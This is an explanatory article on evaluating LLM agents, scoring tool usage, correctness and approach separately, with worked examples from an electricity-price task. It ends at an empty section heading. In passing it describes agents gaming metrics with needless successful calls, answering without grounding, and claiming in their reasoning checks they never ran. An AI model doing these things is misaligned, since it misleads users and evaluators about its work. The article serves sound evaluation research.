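# Scoring LLM agents on tool usage, correctness and approach as separate dimensions

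## What an agent's run contains and what can be scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a request in steps, calling tools such as a database query or a web search and using the results to choose its next step. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Most benchmarks score only the outcome of an attempt, such as the agent's answer or the changes it made to a database. A growing number also score how the agent worked. These benchmarks can give one attempt separate scores for tool usage (whether the agent chose suitable tools, called them correctly and read their output correctly), correctness (whether the result is right) and approach (whether the overall method was a sound way to solve the task).

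The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, under which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition is more useful for evaluation because a model that chooses its own tools leaves a list of its choices for an evaluator to examine.

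### The loop and its record

A tool is a function that runs outside the model and that the agent can call. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs to run. For instance, a call to a database might have the name "run_query" and one argument, an SQL query. Ordinary software executes the call and passes the tool output back to the model.

Agents usually make such calls in a loop introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022). In each turn, the model writes a thought about what it has found and what it still needs, takes an action by calling a tool, and receives the tool's output as an observation. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation and action so far. *ReAct* treats a thought as an extra type of action that adds to the context for later steps but doesn't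 affect the environment or return an observation. The loop stops when the agent gives its final answer or runs out of permitted steps.

A run is the record of one attempt at a task. *AURA-Eval* (2026) writes it as R = (u, τ), where u is the user's instruction and τ = [(t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, oₙ)] is the ordered list of thoughts, actions and observations. Other works call this record a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls the attempt itself a "trial" and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies between attempts. Xu notes in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) that the record ties decisions to evidence and tool outputs, so somebody can audit or replay the run later.

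Some parts of the record are stronger evidence than others. Yao and colleagues valued thoughts because they let people see the basis of each decision. *GroundEval* (2026) scores only what an outsider can observe, because the reasoning a model writes down is not always a faithful account of how it reached its output. Both points seem right. A thought is a good clue to where a run went wrong, but it is weak evidence that the agent did anything. For example, if a thought reads "I have now checked the whole year" and the record contains no query for the whole year, the agent did not do that check.

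The end state, which is the condition of the environment when the run is over, is worth scoring and may lie outside the conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked". Its success depends on whether a reservation now exists in the airline's database.

Agents do fail this way in practice. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives agents 555 business tasks, in areas such as retail and customer support, where tool calls change customer records. In one run, the agent submitted the same $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it made the required calls in the required order. Only the check on the end state failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. For the four systems compared, the success rate was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher when only the reply was scored than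 when every check had to pass.

### Criteria, rubrics and judges

Different criteria apply to different parts of a run. In an example task from Anthropic, a support agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. In the end state, the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. The tool calls must include an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. Criteria for the conversation include whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and whether it based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

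A rubric is a written set of such criteria with rules for awarding points. A dimension is a group of criteria that the evaluator scores and reports separately. Code can check the criteria about the database and the tool calls. A person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that applies the rubric to the run, has to decide whether an explanation was clear. LLM judges are cheaper than experts and can handle free-form text, but they do not always give the same run the same score, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

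### Four runs at one task

An invented task illustrates how ways of scoring differ. An agent has access to a database of electricity prices, and a user asks for the average day-ahead price at one trading hub in 2023. The market sets day-ahead prices the day before delivery, separately for each hour, and a trading hub is a location on the grid that traders use as a reference point. The year has 8,760 hours, and their average price in this fictional database is $48.20 per megawatt-hour. The evaluator accepts any answer within 5 percent of that if the unit is right.

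The task is fictional but ordinary. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses 243 tasks from the work of energy analysts. One is to find the monthly averages of 2023 day-ahead prices at the Houston hub in Texas.

| Run | What the agent did | Final answer | Outcome scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Queried all 8,760 hourly prices and averaged them | $48.20 per megawatt-hour | Pass |
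| B | Made no query at all | $48.20 per megawatt-hour | Pass |
| C | Queried all 8,760 hourly prices and averaged them | $48.20 per kilowatt-hour | Fail |
| D | Queried one day in each month, 288 hours in total, and averaged those | $49.10 per megawatt-hour | Pass |

Run B has the right figure, but its record doesn't show where the figure came from. The model may have seen it in its training data or guessed. Either way, the answer is not grounded, meaning no tool output the agent had received supports it.

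In run C the agent did everything properly except for the last word of its answer, where it gave the price per kilowatt-hour instead of per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour is a thousand kilowatt-hours, so the price in its answer is a thousand times too high.

Each of Run D's queries is valid, with the right hub, year and kind of price, but the run's answer fell within the tolerance by luck. Electricity prices can spike for a few hours or days, so a sample of twelve days may include too many spikes or too few. The agent happened to sample the first of each month. Had it sampled the fifteenth, the average in the same fictional data would have been $57.40, which is 19 percent too high, and the run would have failed.

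### Outcome scoring and process scoring

Outcome scoring uses only the final answer or the end state. The price task changes nothing in the database, so the final answer is the only outcome to score. Runs A, B and D pass, and run C fails. That verdict is fair for a user who needs this number only once, because only run C's answer would mislead them.

The outcome score is a much worse guide to what the agent will do next time. If the user now asks about another hub, run A's procedure will work again, and run C's will work once somebody has fixed the unit. Run B has no procedure to reuse, and run D's will work only if the agent gets lucky again. Yet outcome scoring ranks A, B and D equally, with C below them. *ClawTrack* (2026) argues that a score for the outcome alone cannot separate a principled path from a fortunate shortcut, and so leads developers to improve the wrong things. Outcome scoring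 also discards information from failed runs. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), which covers software agents, notes that an incorrect result may still contain evidence of where the process broke down, as in run C.

Run B is also realistic. Yao and colleagues prompted a model in two ways to answer trivia questions that need several facts, then labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each by hand. When the model reasoned without tools, 14 percent of its correct answers rested on invented reasoning or facts, compared with 6 percent when it could search Wikipedia. These are small samples from a 2022 model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that search made unsupported correct answers less common without eliminating them.

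Process scoring evaluates the steps an agent took, either one at a time or all together. In *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) distinguish stepwise evaluation, which judges each tool call or decision separately, from assessment of the whole trajectory. They object that stepwise evaluation judges each action in isolation and so misses how the steps depend on each other. Run D would pass a stepwise evaluation because each of its twelve queries is fine on its own. The flaw is in the queries taken together, and an evaluator can find it only by comparing the whole run with the question.

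A scorer can check whether an agent's steps could support its answer without prescribing those steps. Anthropic warns against checking for a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of, and advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading its path. This is a convincing argument against requiring a fixed sequence. An agent might have the database compute the average, or download the hourly prices and average them in Python, and a scorer who accepts only one of these is penalizing a difference in style. But neither run B nor run D took a valid route to the average. Anthropic's own worked examples, including the refund task, include required tool calls alongside checks on the result.

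Scoring whole runs is a recent practice. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluation developed alongside agents. Early benchmarks tested whether a model could choose the right function for a single call and fill in its arguments in the right format, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard became the common reference point. As models began to use tools in the middle of longer reasoning, attention moved to completed tasks. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent has to resolve a real issue in a software project, and the result is checked with the project's tests. Later benchmarks used interactive environments such as working websites, desktops and simulated offices, where each action changes what the agent faces next. Nearly all the web and computer benchmarks in the survey still use task success as their measure. Scores for the run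 itself were added to this, and *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes recent work as moving from evaluating final answers to evaluating processes and trajectories.

### Three questions about one run

A scorer can judge whether an agent used its tools properly, whether its result is right, and whether its method was sound. Judging tool use means examining the tool calls and how the agent interpreted their output. To judge the result, the scorer needs only the final answer or end state and something to compare it with. To judge the method, the scorer has to read the whole run against the task, because a method is sound only for a given purpose. Twelve days of prices, for example, would be a reasonable sample for checking that the database works, but might not be for another task.

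Evaluators agree more on separating the result from the process than on which other dimensions to separate. *AgentAtlas* (2026) argues for three parts: whether the outcome is correct, how good the trajectory is, and how well the agent decides when to act, ask, refuse or stop. Banerjee and colleagues report outcome, trajectory, compliance with policy, delay and cost. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) classes both tool use and planning as procedure-focused measures. Akinpelu and colleagues put the choice and order of tools under approach, and score separately whether the sources behind an answer are real and appropriate.

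Run D shows why tool usage and approach should be scored separately. Its queries were faultless but its sampling plan was bad, so a combined score would be middling, and a developer could not tell from it whether the agent had trouble writing queries or deciding which data it needed. The difference matters because a better description of the database tool might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

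Akinpelu and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing their dimensions side by side, with no overall score. They say each dimension catches a failure that a single number would hide. Their definition of approach also directly covers run B. An agent that reaches a correct figure by making up data it should have retrieved keeps its mark for accuracy but loses credit for approach.

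## Scoring tool usage

An agent can go wrong with a tool at six points. The table gives an example of each from the task of averaging one hub's electricity prices for 2023.

| Step | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | Answering from memory, as in run B |
| Selecting the tool | Searching the web for news about power prices when a price database is available |
| Filling in the arguments | Asking the database for 2022 |
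| Executing the call | Sending the query before logging in, so that the database refuses it |
| Reading the output | Taking the highest price in the output for the average |
| Recovering from an error | Sending a refused query again without changing it |

Only some of these mistakes show up as errors. When the database rejects a query, it returns an error message that a program can count. A query for the wrong year, 2022, returns 8,760 valid prices, and the log looks just like run A's. Counting errors is easy and exact, but to catch the wrong year, an evaluator needs a list of the right calls or a judge who understands the task.

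### Counting failed calls

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) defines three rates that a program can compute from the log of a run. The benchmark connects agents to 28 live servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The servers offer 250 tools, from medical calculators to maps. A language model wrote the 104 tasks by looking for chains of tools in which one tool's output is useful as another's input. It then reworded each task as a conversational request that names no tools, and people checked the results. In one task, the user wants a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with drive times, park alerts and a forecast for each day. The agent has up to 20 rounds and can call several tools in each. Every task also includes ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools for the agent to ignore.

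Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in one run. One call names a tool that doesn't exist, two have arguments in the wrong format, and one is well formed but times out. The other 16 work. In the table, "schema" means a tool's declaration of the arguments it takes and their required types.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-name rate | Calls to a tool that exists ÷ all calls | 19/20 = 95% |
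| Schema compliance | Calls to an existing tool whose arguments fit its schema ÷ calls to an existing tool | 17/19 = 89% |
| Execution success | Calls that return a valid result without a runtime error ÷ all calls | 16/20 = 80% |

Schema compliance and execution success have different denominators. Schema compliance leaves out the call to the non-existent tool, so that mistake doesn't also count against the agent's formatting. Execution success includes every call, so all four failures lower it. Rates with similar names in other work may not be comparable, because their denominators may differ. For example, *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports invented tools and malformed calls as shares of all attempted calls.

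Execution success also partly measures server reliability. A correct call can time out, and an agent tested on live servers can lose marks because an external website was down. An evaluator can correct for this by sorting the error messages, attributing timeouts to the server and missing arguments to the agent.

Another weakness is that an agent can raise its execution success by making unnecessary calls that work. If the agent in the example made 20 more of these calls, its execution success would rise from 80 to 90 percent.

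Even a perfect score on all three rates is weak evidence of good tool use. Run D, which sampled only twelve days, would get 100 percent on each. The rates also do little to separate good models, since Wang and colleagues found that several strong ones got names and schemas right more than 98 percent of the time. They are most useful for detecting serious problems, because a low rate means that something is badly wrong with the agent or with the description of a tool.

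### Finding where a run first breaks

A rate over all calls ignores their order. If an agent makes three calls and one fails, its execution success is 67 percent whether the failure comes first or last. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a run gets before its first invalid call.

A prefix is the first k calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it meets these conditions:

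- the tool is available to the agent;
- the arguments fit the tool's schema;
- any values the call refers to exist and have the right type;
- the state of the environment allows the call.

A program replays the calls in order against the benchmark's environment and stops at the first one that fails. It needs no LLM judge. It also needs no list of correct calls, so an agent that makes an unusual sequence of calls gets full credit as long as each one works.

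In one example, a user wants to delete a contact. The agent first tries to delete it by passing the phone number instead of the contact's stored identifier. Both are strings, so the call fits the schema, but no contact has the phone number as its identifier, so the environment rejects the call. The agent then searches for the phone number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact, so the task succeeds.

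The first-error depth, F, is the position of the first failed call. If a run has T calls and none fails, F is T + 1. In the contact example T = 3 and F = 1. Rezaeian and colleagues build their other measures from these two numbers and the final result:

- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs in which no call fails, so that F = T + 1.
- The prefix executability curve gives, for each depth k, the share of all runs with F > k. It falls when calls fail, but also when runs simply end before depth k.
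- The normalized area under that curve is the average of (F − 1)/T, which is the fraction of a run that comes before its first failure. The contact run scores 0. A three-call run that failed only on its last call would score 0.67.
- The recovery rate is the number of runs that succeeded after a failed call, divided by the number of runs with a failed call.

The final success rate then splits into two parts. If q is the trajectory executability rate, s is the success rate of runs without a failed call, and r is the recovery rate, then

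success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r.

Two agents can succeed equally often but differ greatly in how many of their runs contain failed calls. Rezaeian and colleagues ran three models in four agent designs on 564 tasks, for 6,768 runs in total. The designs included the plain *ReAct* loop, one that followed a plan the model had written in advance, and one that also checked the plan before execution. On 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, GPT-5.4 succeeded 94 percent of the time with both the unchecked and the checked plan, but the share of runs free of failed calls was 47 percent with the unchecked plan and 94 percent with the checked one.

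Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan was the most extreme case. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no failed call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190 runs, 138 still succeeded. The formula gives a success rate of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74, and 93 percent of the successes came after a failed call.

Whether that is a problem depends on the tools. A rejected query wastes a second or two, but in a workflow that moves money or changes records, an early failure can be expensive or hard to repair.

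A recovery rate should always come with the number of runs behind it, because the rate is easy to misread by itself. On the same 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 recovered in 88 percent of the 106 runs that had a failed call when its plan was unchecked, and in none of the 12 such runs when its plan was checked. The rate alone makes the unchecked plan look better, although it had failed calls in far more runs.

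Checking plans did not help in every setting. On 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5.4 had its highest share of failure-free runs, 95 percent, with the plain *ReAct* loop. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that what a user says mid-conversation can make an advance plan out of date, though they did not test this. They ran each task only once per model and design, so the results don't measure how much an agent varies when it repeats a task.

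Executability has a more basic limit, which the paper acknowledges. A call can be executable and still request the wrong thing, as the query for 2022 prices does.

### Comparing calls with a reference list

To detect a call that works but is wrong, an evaluator can write down the calls that the task requires and compare the agent's calls with that list. The simplest measures take one step at a time:

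- selection accuracy = steps at which the agent chose the reference's tool ÷ all steps
- argument accuracy = calls with the right tool and the right arguments ÷ calls with the right tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) reports mistakes instead of accuracy. On 102 tasks with a registry of 100 tools, it counts the steps at which the tool the agent chooses differs from the next tool in the reference. This strict rule can penalize valid alternatives.

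*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) measures tool use with a single accuracy score, the number of correct calls divided by all calls. A call is correct if the agent picks the right tool, gives it valid arguments and calls it at the right moment. An evaluator can also give partial credit for the right tool with the wrong arguments. A single score is easy to report, but it makes it hard to tell what to fix. If partial credit is half a point, a score of 0.5 could mean that the agent picks the wrong tool half the time and makes correct calls otherwise, or that it always picks the right tool but always gets the arguments wrong.

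Selection accuracy also depends on how many tools the agent has to choose from. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde et al., 2026) compared a fixed list of five candidate tools with shorter lists whose length varied by query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1 percent of the time from the fixed list and 93.1 percent of the time from the shorter ones. On queries of medium difficulty, where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, its accuracy was 60.9 percent with the fixed list and 76.8 percent with the shorter ones. A selection accuracy score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many tools the agent saw.

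An evaluator can also compare the agent's whole list of calls with the reference list. For example, the reference for a refund task might have four calls: check the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy and issue the refund. The strictest comparison requires exactly these calls in this order. A looser one requires the same order but allows other calls in between. The loosest requires only that each call appears somewhere in the run.

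Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a call in the reference, so extra calls lower it. Recall is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made, so missing calls lower it. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* combines them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and adds sequence similarity to measure order. Sequence similarity is the length of the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer list.

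| The agent's calls | Exact order | In order, extras allowed | Any order | Precision | Recall | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, order, policy, refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Identity, order, help article, policy, refund | Fail | Pass | Pass | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.80 |
| Identity, policy, order, refund | Fail | Fail | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0.75 |
| Order, policy, refund | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

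The agent in the last row issued a refund without checking the customer's identity. It still has perfect precision and the same sequence similarity as the agent in the row above, whose only deviation was reading the policy before looking up the order. These scores weight every call equally, so if one call is essential, the evaluator has to make it a separate criterion, as Anthropic did with the identity check in its refund task.

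The results also depend on what counts as the same call. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) checks only that the name of each expected tool appears in the run at least once, and ignores arguments, outputs and order. It uses this score only to supplement answer accuracy. On the price task, this check would give run D full marks, because both run D and the reference call the query tool. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small language models to reason with a calculator, counts a call as a match only if it has the right quantities, kind of operation and position in the run.

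Repeated calls also need a rule. If the evaluator compares sets of distinct calls, it ignores duplicates, so the agent in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that submitted a checkout twice would lose no points.

Arguments that are dates or identifiers are easy to compare, but free text is harder because two SQL queries can look quite different and return the same rows. Comparing the rows instead solves this, as long as the data hasn't changed since the expert wrote the reference.

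### What needs judgement

For many tasks, nobody has written a reference list, or too many different lists would be acceptable. A judge then has to read the run and decide whether the calls made sense. Wang and colleagues use an LLM as the judge and have it score two aspects of tool usage from 1 to 10. Tool appropriateness is whether the agent chose suitable tools for each part of the task, and parameter accuracy is whether the arguments were correct and complete. The judge sees the agent's answer, a summary of the run and the list of available tools. Unlike the agent, it also sees a precise version of the vague request the agent received and notes on which tools depend on others.

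Both scores are based on proportions. If 16 of 20 tools were the best choice, tool appropriateness is 8, and if 12 were, it is 6. Using proportions keeps long tasks comparable with short ones, since an agent that makes 40 calls has more chances to make a mistake than one that makes 5.

The judge's instructions count a tool choice as perfect only if the tool was optimal, the arguments were ideal, no call was redundant and the agent handled every error gracefully, among other conditions. If the agent completes part of a task correctly but makes one redundant call, that part counts as 0 percent perfect. A low score for tool appropriateness could mean that the agent chose bad tools, or that it chose good ones and called one of them twice. The rubric has a separate score for redundancy and parallel calls, so the appropriateness score mixes two things the rubric was supposed to keep apart. The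 instructions also score the same defect rate inconsistently, giving 20 percent an 8 in one example and a 7 in another.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework with a separate LLM judge for each aspect of a run. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Two of the judges assess tool usage, and each gives a score from 0 to 3.

The tool-selection judge looks only at the choice of tool. It considers whether a better tool was available, whether the agent followed any instruction to use a particular tool, and whether the step needed a tool at all. For example, an agent is at fault if it has to inspect the text of a PDF but gives its final answer without opening the file.

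The tool-calling judge evaluates the arguments the agent passes to a tool and how the agent uses the result. Arguments must have the right format and make sense for the task. In one example, the agent needs to find 2024 base pay bands for a particular job level in the United States but searches for "salary". The query is valid but far too vague, and the agent doesn't refine it when the results are irrelevant. In another, a search returns no results, but the agent still attributes a fact to it.

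Neither judge marks an agent down for a bad tool. Jia and colleagues leave out anything the agent can't control, such as a search engine that ranks results poorly or a batch-processing tool that runs slowly. How the agent responds to such problems does count, so if a tool returns an error and the agent carries on as if the call had worked, that is a tool-calling fault. This boundary seems right, and applying it to the execution success rate would fix that metric's problem with timeouts.

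Some evidence suggests that selecting tools and calling them are different skills. Jia and colleagues compared which of a web-research agent's runs each judge flagged as having a problem. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.03 between the tool-selection and tool-calling judges, so knowing that an agent chose a bad tool gives almost no information about whether it also called a tool badly. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the low figure, because both judges gave very similar scores when they repeated the evaluation. Kappa between the tool-calling and efficiency judges was much higher, at 0.47, probably because an agent that gets its arguments wrong has to try again.

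*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single pass-or-fail criterion instead. The benchmark gives agents 511 tools in 16 simulated apps, and users send photos and screenshots that the agent must act on. To pass, tool use must be "valid, sufficient, and consistent with the task constraints". The judge may require a particular tool or sequence only if the task requires it. It must rely on tool results, database changes and images, and ignore the agent's claims of success.

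A separate criterion covers side effects, such as extra changes to a database or a message to the wrong person. This is useful because an agent can complete a task with sensible calls and then do something that nobody asked for. Two scores from 0 to 3 help a developer more than a single verdict on tool use, since a failure could come from any of the six steps. The word "sufficient" is a good addition because it covers calls that the agent should have made but didn't. A judge can easily overlook these when its instructions are all about the calls the agent did make.

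### Hard cases

These schemes agree on obvious mistakes, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but disagree on cases that are less clearly about tool usage.

**A valid call to the wrong database.** Suppose the price database has a companion that holds real-time prices, which the market sets around the time of delivery, and the agent averages those by mistake. In the fictional data, their average is $47.10 per megawatt-hour, which is within 5 percent of the day-ahead average, so the answer passes. Every call in the run also has a valid tool name, matches the schema and executes. Only a judge or a reference list can catch the mistake, and the list has to include arguments if the two databases share a query tool.

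This is a fault in tool usage, but whether it counts as a selection error or a calling error depends on how the developer set up the tools. If each database has its own tool, the agent selected the wrong tool. If one tool covers both databases and takes the database name as an argument, the agent selected the right tool but passed the wrong argument, even though the underlying mistake is the same. Separate scores for selection and calling are therefore useful for debugging an agent with a fixed set of tools, but comparisons between agents with different sets should use the overall tool usage score.

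**A needless call that does no harm.** Suppose the agent in run A first asks the database for a list of hubs, even though the user has already given the hub's exact name. If the reference contains only one query, the agent's precision drops to one half. Under the strict standard in *MCP-Bench*, the agent gets no credit for that part of the task because of the redundant call. Jia and colleagues mark an agent down for choosing a tool when it needed none, but leave repeated calls and wasted resources to the efficiency judge. Under Ma and colleagues' criterion, the agent's tool use is still valid and sufficient, although the side-effects judge might flag the extra call.

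The most sensible policy is to record a harmless call that seems unnecessary as extra resource use, not as a fault in tool usage. Calls often look unnecessary only in hindsight. If the database had held two hubs with similar names, the list would have prevented a mistake. This policy doesn't apply to calls that change data or send private information somewhere, because those aren't harmless.

Counting calls can still show whether an agent overuses its tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) presents When2Tool, a benchmark that reports answer accuracy and the total number of calls at three levels of difficulty. If a new version of an agent makes fewer calls on the easy tasks and is just as accurate, it has probably stopped making unnecessary calls. If it makes fewer calls at every level and its accuracy falls on the hard tasks, it has cut useful calls too.

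An agent can call a tool correctly and then misread the output. Suppose the database returns an average of $48.20 and a maximum of $412.00, and the agent reports $412.00 as the average. Jia and colleagues count this error under tool calling. Neither of the tool-usage scores in *MCP-Bench* covers it, because the tool was appropriate and the arguments were accurate. It would instead lower a task-completion score for whether the agent's claims are grounded in tool outputs. Counting the error under tool calling is better for a developer, who can respond by making the output clearer, for example by labelling the columns.

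Code can do a small part of this scoring. *ARCHER* measures observation consistency, the share of calculator calls whose recorded output matches what the calculator actually returns for that expression. This detects outputs that a model made up, but not cases where an agent received the right output and misunderstood it.

An evaluator can tell a misread result from a mistake in writing up by checking which unit the agent wrote just after it received the tool's output. If the unit is already wrong there, the agent misread the result. In run C, which gave the price per kilowatt-hour, the agent had the right unit at that point and changed it only in the final answer. It used the tool correctly, so run C should lose marks for correctness but keep full marks for tool usage.

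**A run with no calls.** All three rates in *MCP-Bench* divide by a count of calls, so for run B each is zero divided by zero. If the software skips undefined values, an agent that answers nine questions from memory and makes one faultless call on the tenth gets a perfect average. *ARCHER* avoids dividing by zero by setting the denominator to at least 1, which gives a run without calls a precision and recall of 0. Those scores are right for run B, but an agent that used no tools on a task that required none would also get 0.

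Rezaeian and colleagues have a better rule. They treat a run without tool calls as a single "no-tool action", which is executable only if the benchmark allows the agent to complete the task without tools. The judges' criteria lead to much the same result. Jia and colleagues give the lowest score for tool selection when an agent relies on something other than a tool where one is necessary. Making no calls also can't be sufficient for a task that needs one.

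The evaluator should decide whether each task requires a tool before looking at any runs. If the agent calls no tool, its score for tool usage should be zero when the task requires one and blank when it doesn't. A perfect score in the second case would reward the agent for something it never did. The price task requires a query, so run B gets zero for tool usage even though its answer is right.

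## Scoring correctness

An evaluator scores correctness by using a rule to compare the agent's result with a reference, which is the answer or end state that an expert considers right. Different rules can give different verdicts. The table applies three common rules to five possible answers to the price task, where the reference is "$48.20 per megawatt-hour".

| Answer | Same text as the reference | Contains "48.20" | One figure within 5 percent, with the right unit |
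|---|---|---|---|
| $48.20 per megawatt-hour (runs A and B) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 48.2 USD/MWh | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| $48.20 per kilowatt-hour (run C) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $49.10 per megawatt-hour (run D) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Either $48.20 or $61.70 per megawatt-hour | Fail | Pass | Fail |

### Matching a single answer

Exact matching requires the answer to be identical to the reference text, so it rejects "48.2 USD/MWh" even though it means the same thing. It works well for results that have only one possible form, such as an order number. Substring matching looks for the reference text anywhere in the answer. It tolerates extra words, but it also passes run C and the answer that hedges between two prices. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a substring check can pass an answer that has "not" in front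 of the right text, or one that lists every possibility. The paper assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them decided whether a result was right.

A numerical tolerance accepts any figure close enough to the reference. Akinpelu and colleagues set an absolute and a relative limit, for example 2 units and 10 percent, and accept an answer that meets either one. For a reference of $48.20, the 10 percent limit is looser and allows anything from $43.38 to $53.02. For a reference of $5, the absolute limit is looser, and an answer of $7 passes although it is 40 percent too high. The evaluator therefore has to choose limits that suit the size of the reference value.

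A tolerance should cover only legitimate differences, such as rounding. Two correct averages of the same 8,760 prices should agree to the cent, so a 5 percent tolerance is looser than the price task needs. A 1 percent tolerance would fail run D, whose answer is 1.9 percent too high. An estimate of a battery's future revenue needs a wider tolerance because it depends on modelling choices.

### Lists of expected facts

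Many answers contain several facts, and some can be right while others are wrong. EnergyEvals, a benchmark by Akinpelu and colleagues, handles this with a list of up to five expected attributes per task, each a specific number, name or conclusion. A language model extracts the attributes from the reference answer, and experts review them. The score is the fraction of listed attributes that the agent's answer matches.

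Suppose a user asks for a hub's average price in 2023, its most expensive and cheapest months, and the average price in each. With limits of 2 dollars or 10 percent, an invented answer might score as follows.

| Expected attribute | Agent's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the year: $48.20 | $46.00 | Yes (4.6 percent off) |
| Most expensive month: August | August | Yes |
| Average for August: $91.50 | $104.00 | No (13.7 percent off) |
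| Cheapest month: April | March | No |
| Average for April: $24.00 | $25.50, for March | No |

The score is 2/5, or 0.4. A judge might overlook the month in the last row and award 0.6, because $25.50 is within 10 percent of $24.00. EnergyEvals has three models from different providers judge each answer and takes the median, so one such mistake would leave the score at 0.4.

Nothing outside the list affects this score. If the agent had added that prices were negative throughout June, which is false, it would still get 0.4. An evaluator who cares about false additions needs a separate criterion for them.

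*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) also gives partial credit for individual claims. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks that use 36 live servers, and each task has a list of claims that a correct answer must contain. An LLM judge scores each claim 1 if the answer fulfils it, 0.5 if the answer partly fulfils it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the task's coverage, and the pass mark is 0.75.

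In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie for first place among the campaigns, their start dates and their localities. One agent found the abstract but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place and told the user it could find no data. Full credit for the two claims about the paper would give it a coverage of 0.4. An agent that found one of the three winning campaigns but missed the tie might get (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6, which also fails.

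An answer that misses one claim out of five passes with a score of 0.8, even if that claim was the one the user most needed. The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. When Bandi and colleagues raised it from 0.65 to 0.85, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate fell from 71.4 to 53.8 percent, although the ranking of the 13 models hardly changed. The benchmark's pass rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user gets everything they asked for. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a task as solved only if every sub-question is right.

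### Completeness and grounding

An answer can be true but incomplete. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested agents on 690 office tasks with search tools that mostly return no more than five results at a time. Some agents received five calendar events and assumed there were no others. If such an agent lists those five when the calendar has eight, its list is correct but omits three events. A judge who only checks the agent's statements for errors would miss the omission, but comparing the answer with a list of expected facts would reveal it.

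Grounding is also distinct from correctness, because it concerns the evidence for a claim. Run B's price is true but ungrounded. An answer can also be grounded but wrong. If the database contains the wrong prices for August, an agent that averages all 8,760 hours will report exactly what its tool returned and still give the wrong answer. It should lose marks for correctness but not for grounding, so the developer knows to repair the database rather than the agent.

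Comparing an answer with a reference can reveal errors in the tools' data only if the reference comes from a different source. If an expert computed the reference from the same faulty database the agent used, the agent's wrong answer will match it and the error will go undetected. The claims in *MCP-Atlas* rest entirely on tool outputs, so a perfect score means that the answer agrees with those outputs.

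An evaluator also can't tell from the answer alone whether it is grounded. EnergyEvals scores source validity, but its judge sees the answer and a list of suggested steps, not the record of what the agent did. The judge is instructed to accept a source if it is plausible and the agent had access to it. If run B's answer ended with "Source: the price database", it could score well. The judge would need the list of tool calls to detect the missing query.

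### Hiding the method from the correctness judge

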